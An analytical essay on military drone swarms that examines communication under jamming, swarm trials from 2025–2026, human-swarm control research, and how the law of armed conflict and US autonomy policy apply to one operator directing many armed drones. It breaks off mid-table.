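Relays can keep a swarm in contact with its operator using fewer cables, or none. High-flying drones can pass messages between the two, and *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework* suggests using damaged drones that can still fly as relays. In principle, a single drone on a cable could also pass orders to the others over short radio links, but the rest would lose contact if the enemy shot it down.

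Some radios resist jamming by hopping rapidly between frequencies, and stealthy military radios make their signals harder for an enemy to detect and block. US fighter aircraft already use such links, although Scharre notes that their range and bandwidth are limited. In *Anti-Jamming based on Beam-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior*, Silva and Grilo (2025) combined steerable antennas with changes in the swarm's formation and in the route its messages took. This reduced the effect of jamming in simulation, but they assumed that the drones also had a separate, slower link that was harder to jam.

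### A different problem from the number of drones

A single drone or a swarm of 100 that loses contact can either follow a decision that people made in advance or have its onboard software make one. No more than six real aircraft flew together at Yuma, fewer than the 8 to 12 robots that researchers often give as the limit for direct control. The aircraft still needed a way to work without their commander because the link could fail.

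An operator cannot send orders to a swarm that has lost its link, but addressing the swarm as a group helps when the link is only slow. At 100 bits per second, sending a separate 1,000-bit order to each of 100 drones would take almost 17 minutes, while sending one order of that size to the whole group would take ten seconds.

A swarm that loses its link does not necessarily need authority to choose its own goals. Before take-off, people can write a plan that specifies how the drones should respond to certain events, much as both OFFSET teams linked one tactic to the next. The drones could then survey the ten buildings and return without contacting the operator or choosing a new goal. But if something happens that the plan does not cover, such as the launcher driving away during a long outage, the swarm must either let it go or have permission to change the plan without asking.

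## Do the swarms tested and used in 2025 and 2026 bear the argument out?

Most swarms that armed forces tested or used in 2025 and 2026 were about as small as CODE's team of six real aircraft at Yuma. A single operator directed several attack drones at once, both in tests and in combat in Ukraine. But these groups were far smaller than the hundred drones in the argument, and much of what is known about them comes from companies that sell the software.

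### Two systems in Ukraine

The Ukrainian company Swarmer had its first reported success in September 2025, with three drones under one operator. The operator used a scout drone to find a target, and two bombers then attacked it automatically. The Straits Times also reports the company's claim that it has tested swarms of up to 25 drones, but the claim does not include how many people directed them or what the drones had to do.

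Pasika ("apiary"), made by Sine Engineering in Lviv, works with first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot normally steers by video from an onboard camera. With Pasika, the drones navigate to an area on their own and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them to strike targets he has identified. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard credits the system with stopping massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones.

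His account is plausible. A pilot who steers each FPV drone by hand has to finish one flight before starting the next, so if each flight takes five minutes, the fifth drone strikes after 25 minutes. If five drones are already circling and each needs a 15-second order, the last one gets its order after 75 seconds. In the fan-out formula, Pasika increases neglect time, which is close to zero for a drone flown by hand. The operator can then direct several drones without addressing them as a group.

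Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the mesh networks the drones use to share data are hard to scale up. If they are right, radio networks currently limit the size of Ukraine's swarms more than operators' attention does.

### Live warheads in Florida

In January 2026, a small swarm carried live warheads in a test at Camp Blanding, Florida. Auterion (2026), the American company that supplied the software, announced that one operator had commanded three drones, which destroyed three separate targets. Army Recognition dates this test to 13 January. DefenseScoop (2026) describes a demonstration at the same base on 8 January, in which one FPV drone led three others towards a column of inflatable tanks. The accounts may describe the same flight, but neither involves more than four drones.

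Auterion's software, Nemyx, runs on each drone. The operator selects a target and the software does the rest, according to The Straits Times. The drones attack targets in order of priority, and if one is lost, another takes over its target. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, adds that each drone would keep pursuing its task even after losing all contact with the operator. An armed drone would then be following the lost-link rule of finishing the last programmed task.

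Auterion has also shown Nemyx with larger groups. Rozouvan reports in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* that at least 20 drones flew as a swarm during a multinational exercise in Hawaii in November 2025. The company's founder, Lorenz Meier, told her that the software "scales significantly beyond current tests". A picture from the exercise shows an operator choosing all four target vehicles, which the drones then engaged on their own. In Munich, Auterion linked ten drones from different manufacturers, but it describes them as "guided by human operators", so the flight is not evidence that one person can direct ten drones.

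### British and naval trials

Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, has given the British Army a test bed of eight drones. By September 2026 the army had completed eight weeks of experiments with it. Two industry teams, the Saab subsidiary BlueBear and a consortium led by Applied Intuition, had demonstrated rival swarm systems for the project. Dstl's announcement does not give the number of operators or any results, such as how often the drones found what they were looking for.

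In June 2026, soldiers from Britain, the United States and Australia tested swarm tactics on Salisbury Plain under the AUKUS security pact. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that up to six drones took off at once to scan designated areas, while software coordinated the mission and sent pictures to the user.

Swarm Aero (2026) claims more for Legion, the control software it used at a US Navy exercise in Key West. It says one operator directed air and sea vehicles through a whole attack, from finding the target to assessing the damage. Its chief executive speaks of "dozens" of vehicles, but the company lists "seven unique platforms" in its results, which could mean seven vehicles or seven types. It also reports three hits from three live shots, too few to show that the system is reliable.

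### Who decided what

| Case | Drones | Operators | What people decided | What software did | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer, Ukraine, September 2025 | 3 | 1 | The target | Carried out the two bombers' attack | The Straits Times |
| Swarmer tests, by early 2026 | Up to 25 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Maker's claim, relayed by The Straits Times |
| Pasika, Ukraine, by early 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | The targets and when to strike | Flew the drones to an area and kept them circling | The Straits Times, with one soldier's account |
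| Nemyx, Hawaii, November 2025 | At least 20 | Not stated | The targets, in the pictured attack | Carried out the attacks | Maker's claim, relayed by Rozouvan |
| Nemyx, Munich, by January 2026 | 10 | More than 1 | Guided the swarm | Coordinated the approach and timed the strikes | Maker's claim, Auterion |
| Camp Blanding, Florida, January 2026 | 3 or 4 | 1, according to the maker | The targets | Flew the drones and coordinated the strikes | Maker's claim, Auterion; US officials, via DefenseScoop |
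| AUKUS trial, Salisbury Plain, June 2026 | Up to 6 | Not stated | The areas to scan | Coordinated the mission and sent pictures | Mediafax |
| Legion, Key West, 2026 | 7 "platforms" | 1 | The plan | Tracked targets, passed them on and assessed damage | Maker's claim, Swarm Aero |
| British Army test bed, 2026 | 8 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Dstl |

People chose the targets or search areas in every case where the table records who chose them. The software flew the drones, timed their attacks and reassigned a target when a drone was lost, which requires little or no goal-level authority. Legion might be an exception, because Swarm Aero calls the whole sequence "autonomous" without making clear whether the operator approved each shot.

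### Small enough to direct one by one

The combat and live-fire groups of known size had three or four drones, or seven if Swarm Aero's platforms were single vehicles. The two military trials without live weapons had six and eight drones. If each order took 15 seconds, one operator could give each of the British Army's eight drones a new task every two minutes, provided each drone could work alone for the 105 seconds between orders, as a drone scanning a field easily could.

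An attack is more demanding. Cummings and Mitchell found that four drones that flew themselves could overload an operator in a simulated attack on air defences. One person cannot fly two FPV drones by hand at once, because each needs constant steering. But once a drone can find its own way to a target, the operator only has to choose the target. With three drones and three targets, as in Florida, the operator could make the three choices one at a time.

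The groups of 20 and 25 are harder to direct this way. A round of individual orders would take five minutes for 20 drones and more than six for 25, which is too slow for an attack on moving vehicles. The evidence for these groups is also the weakest, since both group sizes come from the makers. If Chinese claims that one soldier can direct about 200 drones are true, that would be a much larger exception.

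The American Perdix test flew a swarm of 103 very small drones in 2016, and OFFSET's teams later reported that one person had directed more than 100 vehicles. None of those drones carried live weapons, and the groups of drones that do are still small in 2026.

Coordination can require software even in a small group. Mediafax describes a September test by Lockheed Martin in which defensive drones formed a three-dimensional barrier against an enemy swarm and adjusted it as the attackers changed course. Lockheed Martin says the formation held even when some drones temporarily lost their connection. An operator who had to move each defender separately would probably be too slow, even if there were only eight. The test is evidence for the argument's claim about speed, although the evidence again comes from the manufacturer.

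### The case for saving pilots

For the small groups in the table, needing fewer trained people is a stronger reason to use swarm software than the impossibility of directing each drone. Three drones with a pilot each need three pilots, while Swarmer's group needed one operator. An army that organised 60 drones into groups of three would need 20 operators instead of 60.

Manufacturers and laboratories advertise this benefit. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* describes a system meant to let one operator control a group of drones, and its *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports that the Israeli company Aeronautics says it has demonstrated something similar. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-Control Many* describes a system for only three to six air and ground vehicles. Its operator asks for a result, such as getting a camera on a target,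 instead of telling a vehicle to drive ten metres north-east. An operator could still address six vehicles separately, but asking for results saves effort and allows a faster response when the mission changes.

Swarming may reduce total staffing by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of pilots. The figure of up to six people for one small drone includes those who maintain it, and people still have to change batteries and fit warheads even with swarm software. If each drone had a crew of six, including one pilot, putting three drones under one operator would reduce the total from 18 people to 16. Both OFFSET teams also needed many helpers on the ground.

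A shortage of pilots also has different consequences from a limit on human attention. An army can train more pilots, or assign extra people to the missions where their judgment matters most. If it gives one person many drones to save money, it has chosen to give each drone less human attention.

### Are these really swarms?

Sceptics object that most so-called swarms are not swarms. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* calls true military swarming "largely unproven in combat", and Bates and Quick, who use a strict definition, found no true swarm anywhere. Some cases are doubtful even under the wider definition used here. Nemyx, for instance, mostly shares out targets, as Russia's V2U drones do, although Nemyx also synchronises the attack over radio. Israel is said to have used the first combat swarm in Gaza in 2021, but The Straits Times says it is unclear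 how those drones communicated.

Drones with their own pilots cause most of the damage to Russian forces. Ukraine's president said drones caused about 80% of that damage in 2025, according to Chip.pl. Swarms can account for only a small part of this, since Swarmer's first reported success came in September of that year and Ukrainian companies were still deploying such systems on a small scale in 2026.

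In March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role, but the commentators' descriptions would also fit several hundred pilots flying one drone each.

The sceptics are right about the present, and their evidence weakens the claim that controlling each drone is impossible. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with about as many pilots as drones, which suggests that an army with enough pilots can control every drone in a large attack individually. The attack does not show that one person could direct that many drones, or that armies will be able to afford a pilot for every drone they want to use.

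### Planned numbers

Supporters of swarms reply that there will soon be more drones than any staff of pilots could fly. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion effort to buy cheap one-way attack drones, had ordered 30,000 by the summer of 2026. Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* reports that the program aims to field more than 200,000 by 2027 and to cut the price of each from $5,000 to about $3,000. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 from the winners of its second competition.

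The number of pilots an army needs at any moment depends on how many drones are in the air, so these totals don't translate directly into a number of pilots. A pilot can fly one drone after another, and 1,000 pilots who each used ten a day would get through 200,000 in 20 days. An attack with 300 drones at once would need 300 pilots, or 38 operators if each could direct eight. The reply is therefore strongest for concentrated attacks.

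Some attack drones follow a pre-programmed path and need no pilot during the flight. Swarm software would mainly let them adapt on the way. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 one-way attack drones went to US forces in the Middle East and nearby regions in 2026. The Pentagon has chosen software from Shield AI to pilot its LUCAS attack drones and let them work together. Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy* reports plans for a demonstration in autumn 2026 in which one operator would control a swarm of them. A Pentagon official called the work an "initial step".

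### What the Pentagon is asking for

Swarm Forge, the programme behind the January test in Florida, is meant to develop the ability to use these stocks of drones together. The Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself, made it one of seven priority projects in its AI strategy. According to the programme's call for proposals, the United States "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to deploy large numbers of cheap, coordinated robots.

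The Pentagon is calling for more autonomy than the trials in the table have demonstrated. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reports that it wants drones from different manufacturers to assign roles among themselves, with no single point of failure and "minimal operator intervention". It also wants target-recognition software that can change its confidence thresholds during a mission. A group needed only four drones to qualify for the June trial. For a group that small, the expected jamming is a better reason to limit operator intervention than the number of drones is.

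Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reports that the Pentagon chose 25 participants from 133 submissions for the Swarm Forge trial, which it scheduled for 22 to 26 June at Camp Blanding. In November the office that runs Swarm Forge became the Super Intelligence Office, but its programmes continue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

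On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced progress on the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, the programme that resulted from the $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's intent into machine action. The programme is supposed to let one operator direct a mixed fleet. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes an official as saying that it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations".

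The contest's sample orders are more modest than Donovan's request for software that understands desired effects. One, quoted by Breaking Defense, is to "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". It specifies the vehicles and their formation, leaving the software no choice of goal. Another is for vehicles to hold position and save their batteries until further orders, unless a threat crosses a certain line. It does not specify what they should do if that happens. Unless people had set a standing rule beforehand, the software would have to choose a response itself, so this seemingly simple order to wait would give it goal-level authority.

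ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested the competition entries live and considered whether each one reduced the operator's workload. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends. To test the argument, the results would need to include how many vehicles each operator directed, what orders the operator gave and how often the software carried out those orders wrongly.

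## Can an operator still predict, correct and stop a swarm?

An operator who directs drones as a group gives up some control over each one, even with a perfect radio link. When the operator sends one drone to a church tower, they know where it should be and can redirect it if it strays. But after ordering the whole swarm to spread out over the town, they know only roughly where any one drone will go, and a correction to the group also affects the drones that were doing well.

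How well an operator can predict a swarm depends on how its drones coordinate. A central planner can show the operator each drone's job before the drones set off. The swarm is hardest to predict when coordination is emergent, meaning that each drone reacts only to what is near it.

### Why simple rules produce surprising groups

Emergent behaviour is a pattern in the whole group that appears in no single drone's instructions. The survey *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known model of animal groups. Its three rules resemble those of Reynolds's boids, but each applies only to neighbours within a certain range of distances. The group may form a loose cluster, a rotating ring or one of two kinds of parallel formation, depending on how far each range extends. The pattern also depends on the starting positions, so knowing the model's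 settings is not always enough to predict it.

A smaller example shows how one setting can change the result. Suppose four drones hover above a street at 0, 60, 160 and 220 metres from its western end, at different heights so they cannot collide. At each step, every drone moves to the average position of itself and the drones it can detect.

If the drones can detect one another up to 90 metres away, the first two meet at 30 metres and the last two at 190. The pairs are then 160 metres apart and never join. If the range is 110 metres, the two middle drones can detect each other, and after four steps all four drones are at 110 metres. Raising the range from 90 to 110 metres therefore produces one group instead of two, but raising it from 70 to 90 or from 110 to 130 changes nothing. An operator who had seen only the last two changes would conclude that the range hardly mattered.

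*Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control* (Crandall, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar effect in a simulated swarm modelled on honeybees choosing a nest. Each robot flew out from a central hub in a direction that varied at random. When the researchers reduced this variation, the robots flew further out and tended to find better sites. The setting affected the swarm's choice even though it played no part in how the robots judged sites.

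People can learn to predict some of this. In one experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe in their survey, participants had to choose whether a swarm should disperse or gather to cover as much of a map as possible. Over 50 trials, the share of correct choices rose from 60% to 80%, but participants still chose wrongly one time in five with only two options.

### When an early correction makes things worse

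Fan-out researchers assume that a robot performs worse the longer its operator neglects it. But neglect can help a swarm for a while, and the swarm may do better if the operator lets it settle before giving another order. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) called this "neglect benevolence" in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*.

*Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) formally defines neglect benevolence for a given order, goal and measure of performance, such as the time the swarm takes to reach the goal. A state of the swarm is neglect benevolent if giving the order in that state makes performance worse than waiting would. A swarm exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

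Suppose a group of drones is about to fly 1,000 metres to a station. Its software sets the speed, in metres per second, to 2% of the remaining distance in metres. The operator now wants the group to stop at a church halfway there. If the operator gives the order at once, the group starts at half the speed, because its destination is closer, and takes about 196 seconds to get within 10 metres of the church. If the operator lets the group fly toward the station for 35 seconds first, it is already above the church and can stop there. Waiting helps because the software sets the speed according to the remaining distance. At a constant speed, the group would reach the church no sooner.

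Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems and developed a way to calculate the best moment for an order. In one of Sycara's examples, an immediate order split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, while a later order brought all of them there. In another, robots had to change formation, and the best moment for the order was after 20.6 seconds, while 10 seconds was too early.

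The evidence from human operators is weaker. Walker and colleagues had 21 people steer 40 simulated robots around a field with 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once. When the operator ordered a new heading, each robot at first misread it, often by tens of degrees, and the robots then reduced the error by repeatedly averaging their headings with their neighbours'. In one condition, orders and reports each took ten seconds to arrive, and another added a display that predicted where the robots would be.

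| Condition | Heading orders per person | Connectivity of the swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

The connectivity score is zero if a swarm has split, and it rises as the members become better linked. With a delay, people gave fewer orders and the swarm held together better, which Walker and colleagues take as support for neglect benevolence. But people found the most targets with no delay, when they gave the most orders. The experiment therefore shows that frequent orders can break up a swarm, but it doesn't show that waiting improved the mission's result.

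It is difficult to judge by eye the right moment to give a swarm an order. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and that displaying the values the robots are trying to agree on can help. An operator who can see that a swarm is still turning has less reason to repeat the order.

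### Selecting robots or placing beacons

An operator can also hinder a swarm in ways other than poor timing. In *Human-Swarm Interaction* (2013), Kolling, Sycara and colleagues compared two ways of directing a swarm with each other and with swarms that had no operator. Their 32 participants, mostly students, directed between 50 and 200 simulated robots in five-minute missions. The robots had to find people who appeared at random places on the map, collect information about them and relay it to a base.

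With selection control, the participant drew a rectangle around some robots and gave them one of seven behaviours, such as stopping, spreading out or heading for a point. The robots kept these instructions as they moved. With beacon control, the participant placed a beacon on the map, and every robot within its range, including any that arrived later, adopted the beacon's behaviour.

The table shows the average share of the available information that 100 robots collected. The random swarm shows what would have happened if the operator had done nothing. The seeking swarm also moved at random, but its robots approached any target they detected and stopped there until they had finished. In the repelling swarm, each robot moved away from obstacles and other robots and toward targets.

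| Map | Selection | Beacons | Random swarm | Seeking swarm | Repelling swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49.0% | 38.4% | 64.3% | 67.9% | 73.3% |
| Two rooms | 37.5% | 32.8% | 43.6% | 49.3% | 53.4% |
| Scattered obstacles | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.6% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| Rooms and corridors | 35.4% | 30.3% | 29.1% | 30.0% | 42.1% |
| Both kinds of obstacle, unknown to the operator | 36.5% | 33.6% | 34.6% | 32.7% | 55.6% |

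On the open map, the robots would have collected more information if the operators had left them to wander. Obstacles reduced the operators' results less than those of the random and seeking swarms. On the last two maps, selection had slightly higher averages than those two swarms, but the differences were not statistically significant. The repelling swarm had a higher average than the operators on every map.

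Selection averaged 779 game points, beacons 627 and the seeking swarm 847. On the maps with obstacles alone, the averages were 719, 590 and 695. Beacons seem to have done worse because each instruction affected too many robots. A beacon instruction changed the behaviour of 30 robots on average, compared with 10 for selection, and participants whose beacons affected more robots tended to score lower.

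Larger swarms were also harder to direct, even though Kolling and colleagues kept the total ability of every swarm roughly equal by making the robots in larger swarms less capable. Their trend lines imply that going from 50 robots to 200 lowered scores by about 122 points with selection and 220 with beacons. Scores did not change significantly for swarms without an operator. With 200 robots, people who gave more selection orders tended to score much higher, which suggests that broad orders did not fully replace detailed ones.

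The comparison put the human participants at a disadvantage. Their robots did not approach targets automatically, and Kolling and colleagues estimated that imitating the seeking swarm with beacons would take 225 actions in five minutes, or one every 1.3 seconds. The programmers also knew the exact task in advance, whereas in a real search a person may have to decide whether a target is there. Training probably matters too. An experienced operator who had helped design the interface collected 72% on the open map with selection, though only in a single run.

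### How much the swarm should obey

People helped more in a task that the swarm often got wrong by itself. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (2019), had 100 simulated robots choose the best of several sites. The swarm succeeded in 34% of 300 runs by itself and in 60% of 108 runs when people placed beacons, even though many people had incomplete or false information about the sites.

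Some participants could place eight beacons at once and others only one. When the map gave false information about the sites, the swarm chose the best site in 11 of 12 runs with eight beacons and 7 of 12 with one. Participants with more beacons were more likely to use them to check the information. When the information was correct, the swarm chose the best site in 6 of 12 runs with eight beacons and 11 of 12 with one. In four of those 12 eight-beacon runs, the swarm never reached a decision. Operators could cause this by calling robots away so often that too few gathered behind any site. With only 12 runs in each group, the size of these differences is uncertain.

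Strong influence is also dangerous when the operator is wrong. In a separate simulation, the operator kept sending robots to a good site without knowing that traps surrounded it. The swarm lost at least 80% of its robots with strong beacons and at most 21% with weak ones. Crandall and colleagues warn that an operator with too much influence becomes a single point of failure. They want the swarm to treat human input as additional information and weigh it against what its members have found.

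That method is unsuitable for a stop order, though it may be a good way to choose a nest site. If the operator has seen a hospital that the drones have misidentified as a barracks, the swarm controller should not weigh the order to hold fire against the drones' reports. Neglect benevolence does not justify delaying the order either, because the drones can hold fire without first agreeing on a new formation.

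### How a stop order spreads

An operator can broadcast an order to every drone in range at once. If the operator cannot reach the whole swarm, the order has to enter through one or more drones and travel from neighbour to neighbour. In their survey, Kolling and colleagues describe a swarm of 112 robots in which a single gateway robot received new software and passed it on to the rest.

How fast an order spreads through the swarm depends on whether the other drones recognise it as an order. Sycara compares two kinds of leader robot. An explicit leader sends the operator's instruction with a marker identifying it as one, and each robot that receives it adopts it and passes it on, a process called flooding. A tacit leader only changes its own movement, and its neighbours gradually follow as they average their movements with those of the robots around them. In Sycara's example, flooding took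 20 iterations and averaging took 4,000.

If the robots completed ten iterations a second, flooding would take two seconds and averaging almost seven minutes. In that time, a drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover 30 metres with flooding and 6 kilometres with averaging. A stop order should therefore travel as a marked message, even in a swarm that otherwise coordinates by averaging.

Flooding has drawbacks for orders other than stopping. *Control of Swarms with Multiple Leader Agents* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2014) found that sensing errors affected flooding more than averaging. They should affect a stop order less, since it contains no direction for a faulty sensor to distort. The paper also found that the swarm reached far fewer goals when robots could be two relays from a leader instead of one, but allowing a third or fourth relay made no significant further difference.

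Even a fast order can miss some drones. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 2% chance of missing a broadcast. On average two will miss it, and the chance that all 100 receive it is only 13%. If the operator's equipment sends it three times and the failures are independent, that chance rises to more than 99.9%. But failures are often not independent, because a drone behind a tall building may miss all three broadcasts.

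A drone that misses a stop order continues with its previous order. Its lost-link timer may not trigger, because the drone can still be receiving other messages. In a swarm that reassigns the work of missing members, it might even take over the jobs of the drones that stopped. Designers can reduce these risks by having every drone confirm a stop order and repeating the order to those that have not. The display can then list the drones that may still be moving or attacking. By contrast, in the simulation that Kolling and colleagues used to study selection and beacons, robots cut off from the base disappeared from the operator's screen and wandered around.

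### What a summary shows and hides

An operator does not need to see every drone to steer a group. In another experiment from the survey by Kolling and colleagues, operators who saw only the swarm's centre and average heading did about as well as those who saw every robot's position. In *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders*, Walker, Amraii and colleagues (2014) likewise found that operators could navigate a swarm just as well with restricted information.

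These results apply to moving a swarm but not to finding a faulty drone in it. If one drone out of 100 strays 500 metres to the east, the centre of the swarm shifts by only 5 metres. An operator who watches the centre would probably miss the drone that most needs attention. A better summary would also show the drone furthest from its expected position, the oldest position report and any drone that has not confirmed its last order.

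Some faults affect the whole swarm without making any one drone look wrong. Sasanka Nagavalli's doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon University showed that an adversary could shift the value a whole swarm agreed on just by changing when some members updated their information. A display that flags drones that disagree with the others could miss this, because they would all agree on the wrong value.

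Operators may also stop watching the swarm closely. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that people are less likely to notice an automation failure when the system's reliability has been constant. Heavy workload and fatigue can add to this complacency, but people with too little to do may also lose track of the situation. An operator whose swarm has performed well for weeks could therefore be badly prepared for its first serious mistake.

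### What testing can guarantee

Operators may miss faults during a mission, so it is important to find them beforehand. Mathematicians can prove some properties of a swarm. Kolling and colleagues' survey describes a proof that robots following a certain rule will gather in one place, even as the links between them change. The proof assumes that each robot can learn its neighbours' positions and that there are no obstacles. A method for spreading robots evenly over an area has a similar guarantee, which also fails when there are obstacles, so neither proof would guarantee the result over a town full of buildings.

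Simulation can include buildings, but it covers only the situations that someone thought to simulate. Crandall and colleagues ran their honeybee swarm 30 times in each of ten environments. In eight of them, the average share of robots that chose the best site ranged from 58% to 99.5%. In the other two, it was only 8.8% and 3.3%, because an adequate site was near the hub and the best one was further away, near traps and obstacles. A designer who had tested only those eight would have greatly overestimated the swarm's performance.

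Repeating a test in the same environment can also miss rare failures. A swarm that fails in 1% of runs has a 74% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure. That failure rate might be acceptable for a survey but could be far too high for an armed swarm.

Tests also have to include real operators. Ashcraft and colleagues wrote software that limited how many robots an operator could call in one direction. With two kinds of simulated operator, swarms using this software chose the best site in 52% and 63% of runs, more often than with either of the other settings. With human operators, the swarms chose the best site in only 50% of runs, less often than with either other setting. The software gave people too little influence to break a tie between two similar sites.

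### Is the operator in control only in name?

An operator who cannot see or correct individual drones may seem to be in control only in name. The operator might approve an order, watch a moving shape on a map and learn of a mistake only after a drone has attacked the wrong building. This worry also motivates the demand for meaningful human control over weapons.

But seeing every drone's video would not necessarily give the operator more control. An operator who watched 100 feeds for one second each would miss 99% of what each drone filmed. Sycara describes software that selects the still pictures showing the most new ground. Ten pictures from six 15-minute videos covered 70% of the area, and 100 covered 99%. People made significantly fewer errors with the selected pictures, without any loss in performance. To stop the swarm, an operator could send a single group order that would reach nearly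 all of 100 drones within seconds, whereas separate orders at 15 seconds each would take 25 minutes.

This reply is convincing for keeping a swarm inside an area, moving it or calling it back. It is less convincing for an attack, because the swarm's centre and average heading cannot show that drone 41 has mistaken an ambulance for the launcher. To prevent that attack, the operator needs a picture from drone 41, enough time to judge it and a way to hold back that drone. Group control does not rule this out, since operators in both OFFSET teams could still select particular robots and give them orders. With 100 drones, however, the operator would depend on software to bring up the right picture, and software that classified the ambulance as a launcher with high confidence might not mark the case as doubtful.

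## Do law and military policy require a human decision for each drone?

Neither the law of armed conflict nor American military policy requires a person to decide separately what each armed drone does. The law places duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack, and the requirements of the American policy depend mainly on who selects the targets. One human decision can therefore cover many drones. Governments, campaigners and analysts disagree about how much one decision can cover, especially when software finds a target that nobody had in mind.

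### The duties of people who plan an attack

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. Surveying a school with camera drones is not an attack, so these rules do not limit how many of the drones one operator directs, even if their pictures later lead to an attack.

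Distinction means attackers may aim only at military objectives, such as rocket launchers, and not at civilians or ambulances. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Under the rules on precautions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm.

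The duty to take precautions continues after launch. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as an ambulance does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The protocol does not specify who must do this, so the duty also applies to those who carry out the attack, but software cannot hold a legal duty. If a drone's picture of the ambulance never reaches a person, the mistake may not become apparent to anyone who could stop the attack. The wording can be read leniently, so that the planners have complied if they took every feasible precaution beforehand, or more strictly, so that they breached their duty by sending out a swarm whose mistakes nobody could notice.

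The answer depends largely on what is feasible. A UN protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. At 15 seconds a picture, one operator needs 25 minutes to check 100 targets. That is easy to do before launch if the targets are ammunition depots, but launchers may drive off before one operator has checked them all. Five operators could check them in five minutes. The planners decide how many armed drones each operator receives, so a shortage of time that they created themselves would be a weak excuse. However, the protocol sets no ratio of drones to people.

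### Is a strike by 100 drones one attack or many?

The protocol does not specify how large an attack is. When Britain, Germany, Italy and several other states ratified it, they declared that they would judge military advantage from the attack as a whole and not from isolated parts of it. On this view, 100 drones sent against one airfield could count as one attack, much as several bombers on one raid do, and a single decision could cover them.

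Judging strikes as a group can obscure one that would be excessive on its own, though. Suppose ten drones attack ten launchers. Nine launchers stand in empty fields, and the tenth is next to a block of flats where a strike would probably kill 12 people. Those deaths might pass as proportionate to destroying ten launchers but might well be excessive for destroying one. Calling the strikes a single attack does not remove the duty to take precautions at the tenth launcher. The planners could hold back one drone until that launcher moved, losing only a tenth of the expected advantage in the meantime.

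The protocol also forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. The drafters wrote this rule with area bombing in mind, and a swarm that aimed at each launcher separately would not break it. But the rule shows that planners may not merge targets just for convenience.

The question is harder when software changes the plan. Suppose the first 60 drones put the airfield out of action and the software sends the other 40 to a radar station five kilometres away. If the planners had considered the radar station and approved it as an alternative, their decision arguably covers the second strike. If they had not, the second strike is a new attack that someone would have to decide on, and no person has done so. The number of drones doesn't matter, because the same problem would arise if a single drone chose the radar station.

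### Who selects the targets under American policy

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". It also does not require a "human in the loop", a common phrase for a person who must approve each use of force. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, made the same point about the previous version.

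The directive distinguishes two kinds of weapon by who or what selects their targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. A specific target group must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class, such as a model of tank. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shots.

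The table applies these definitions to swarms that could carry out only the order shown.

| Order to the swarm | How the directive would probably treat it |
|---|---|
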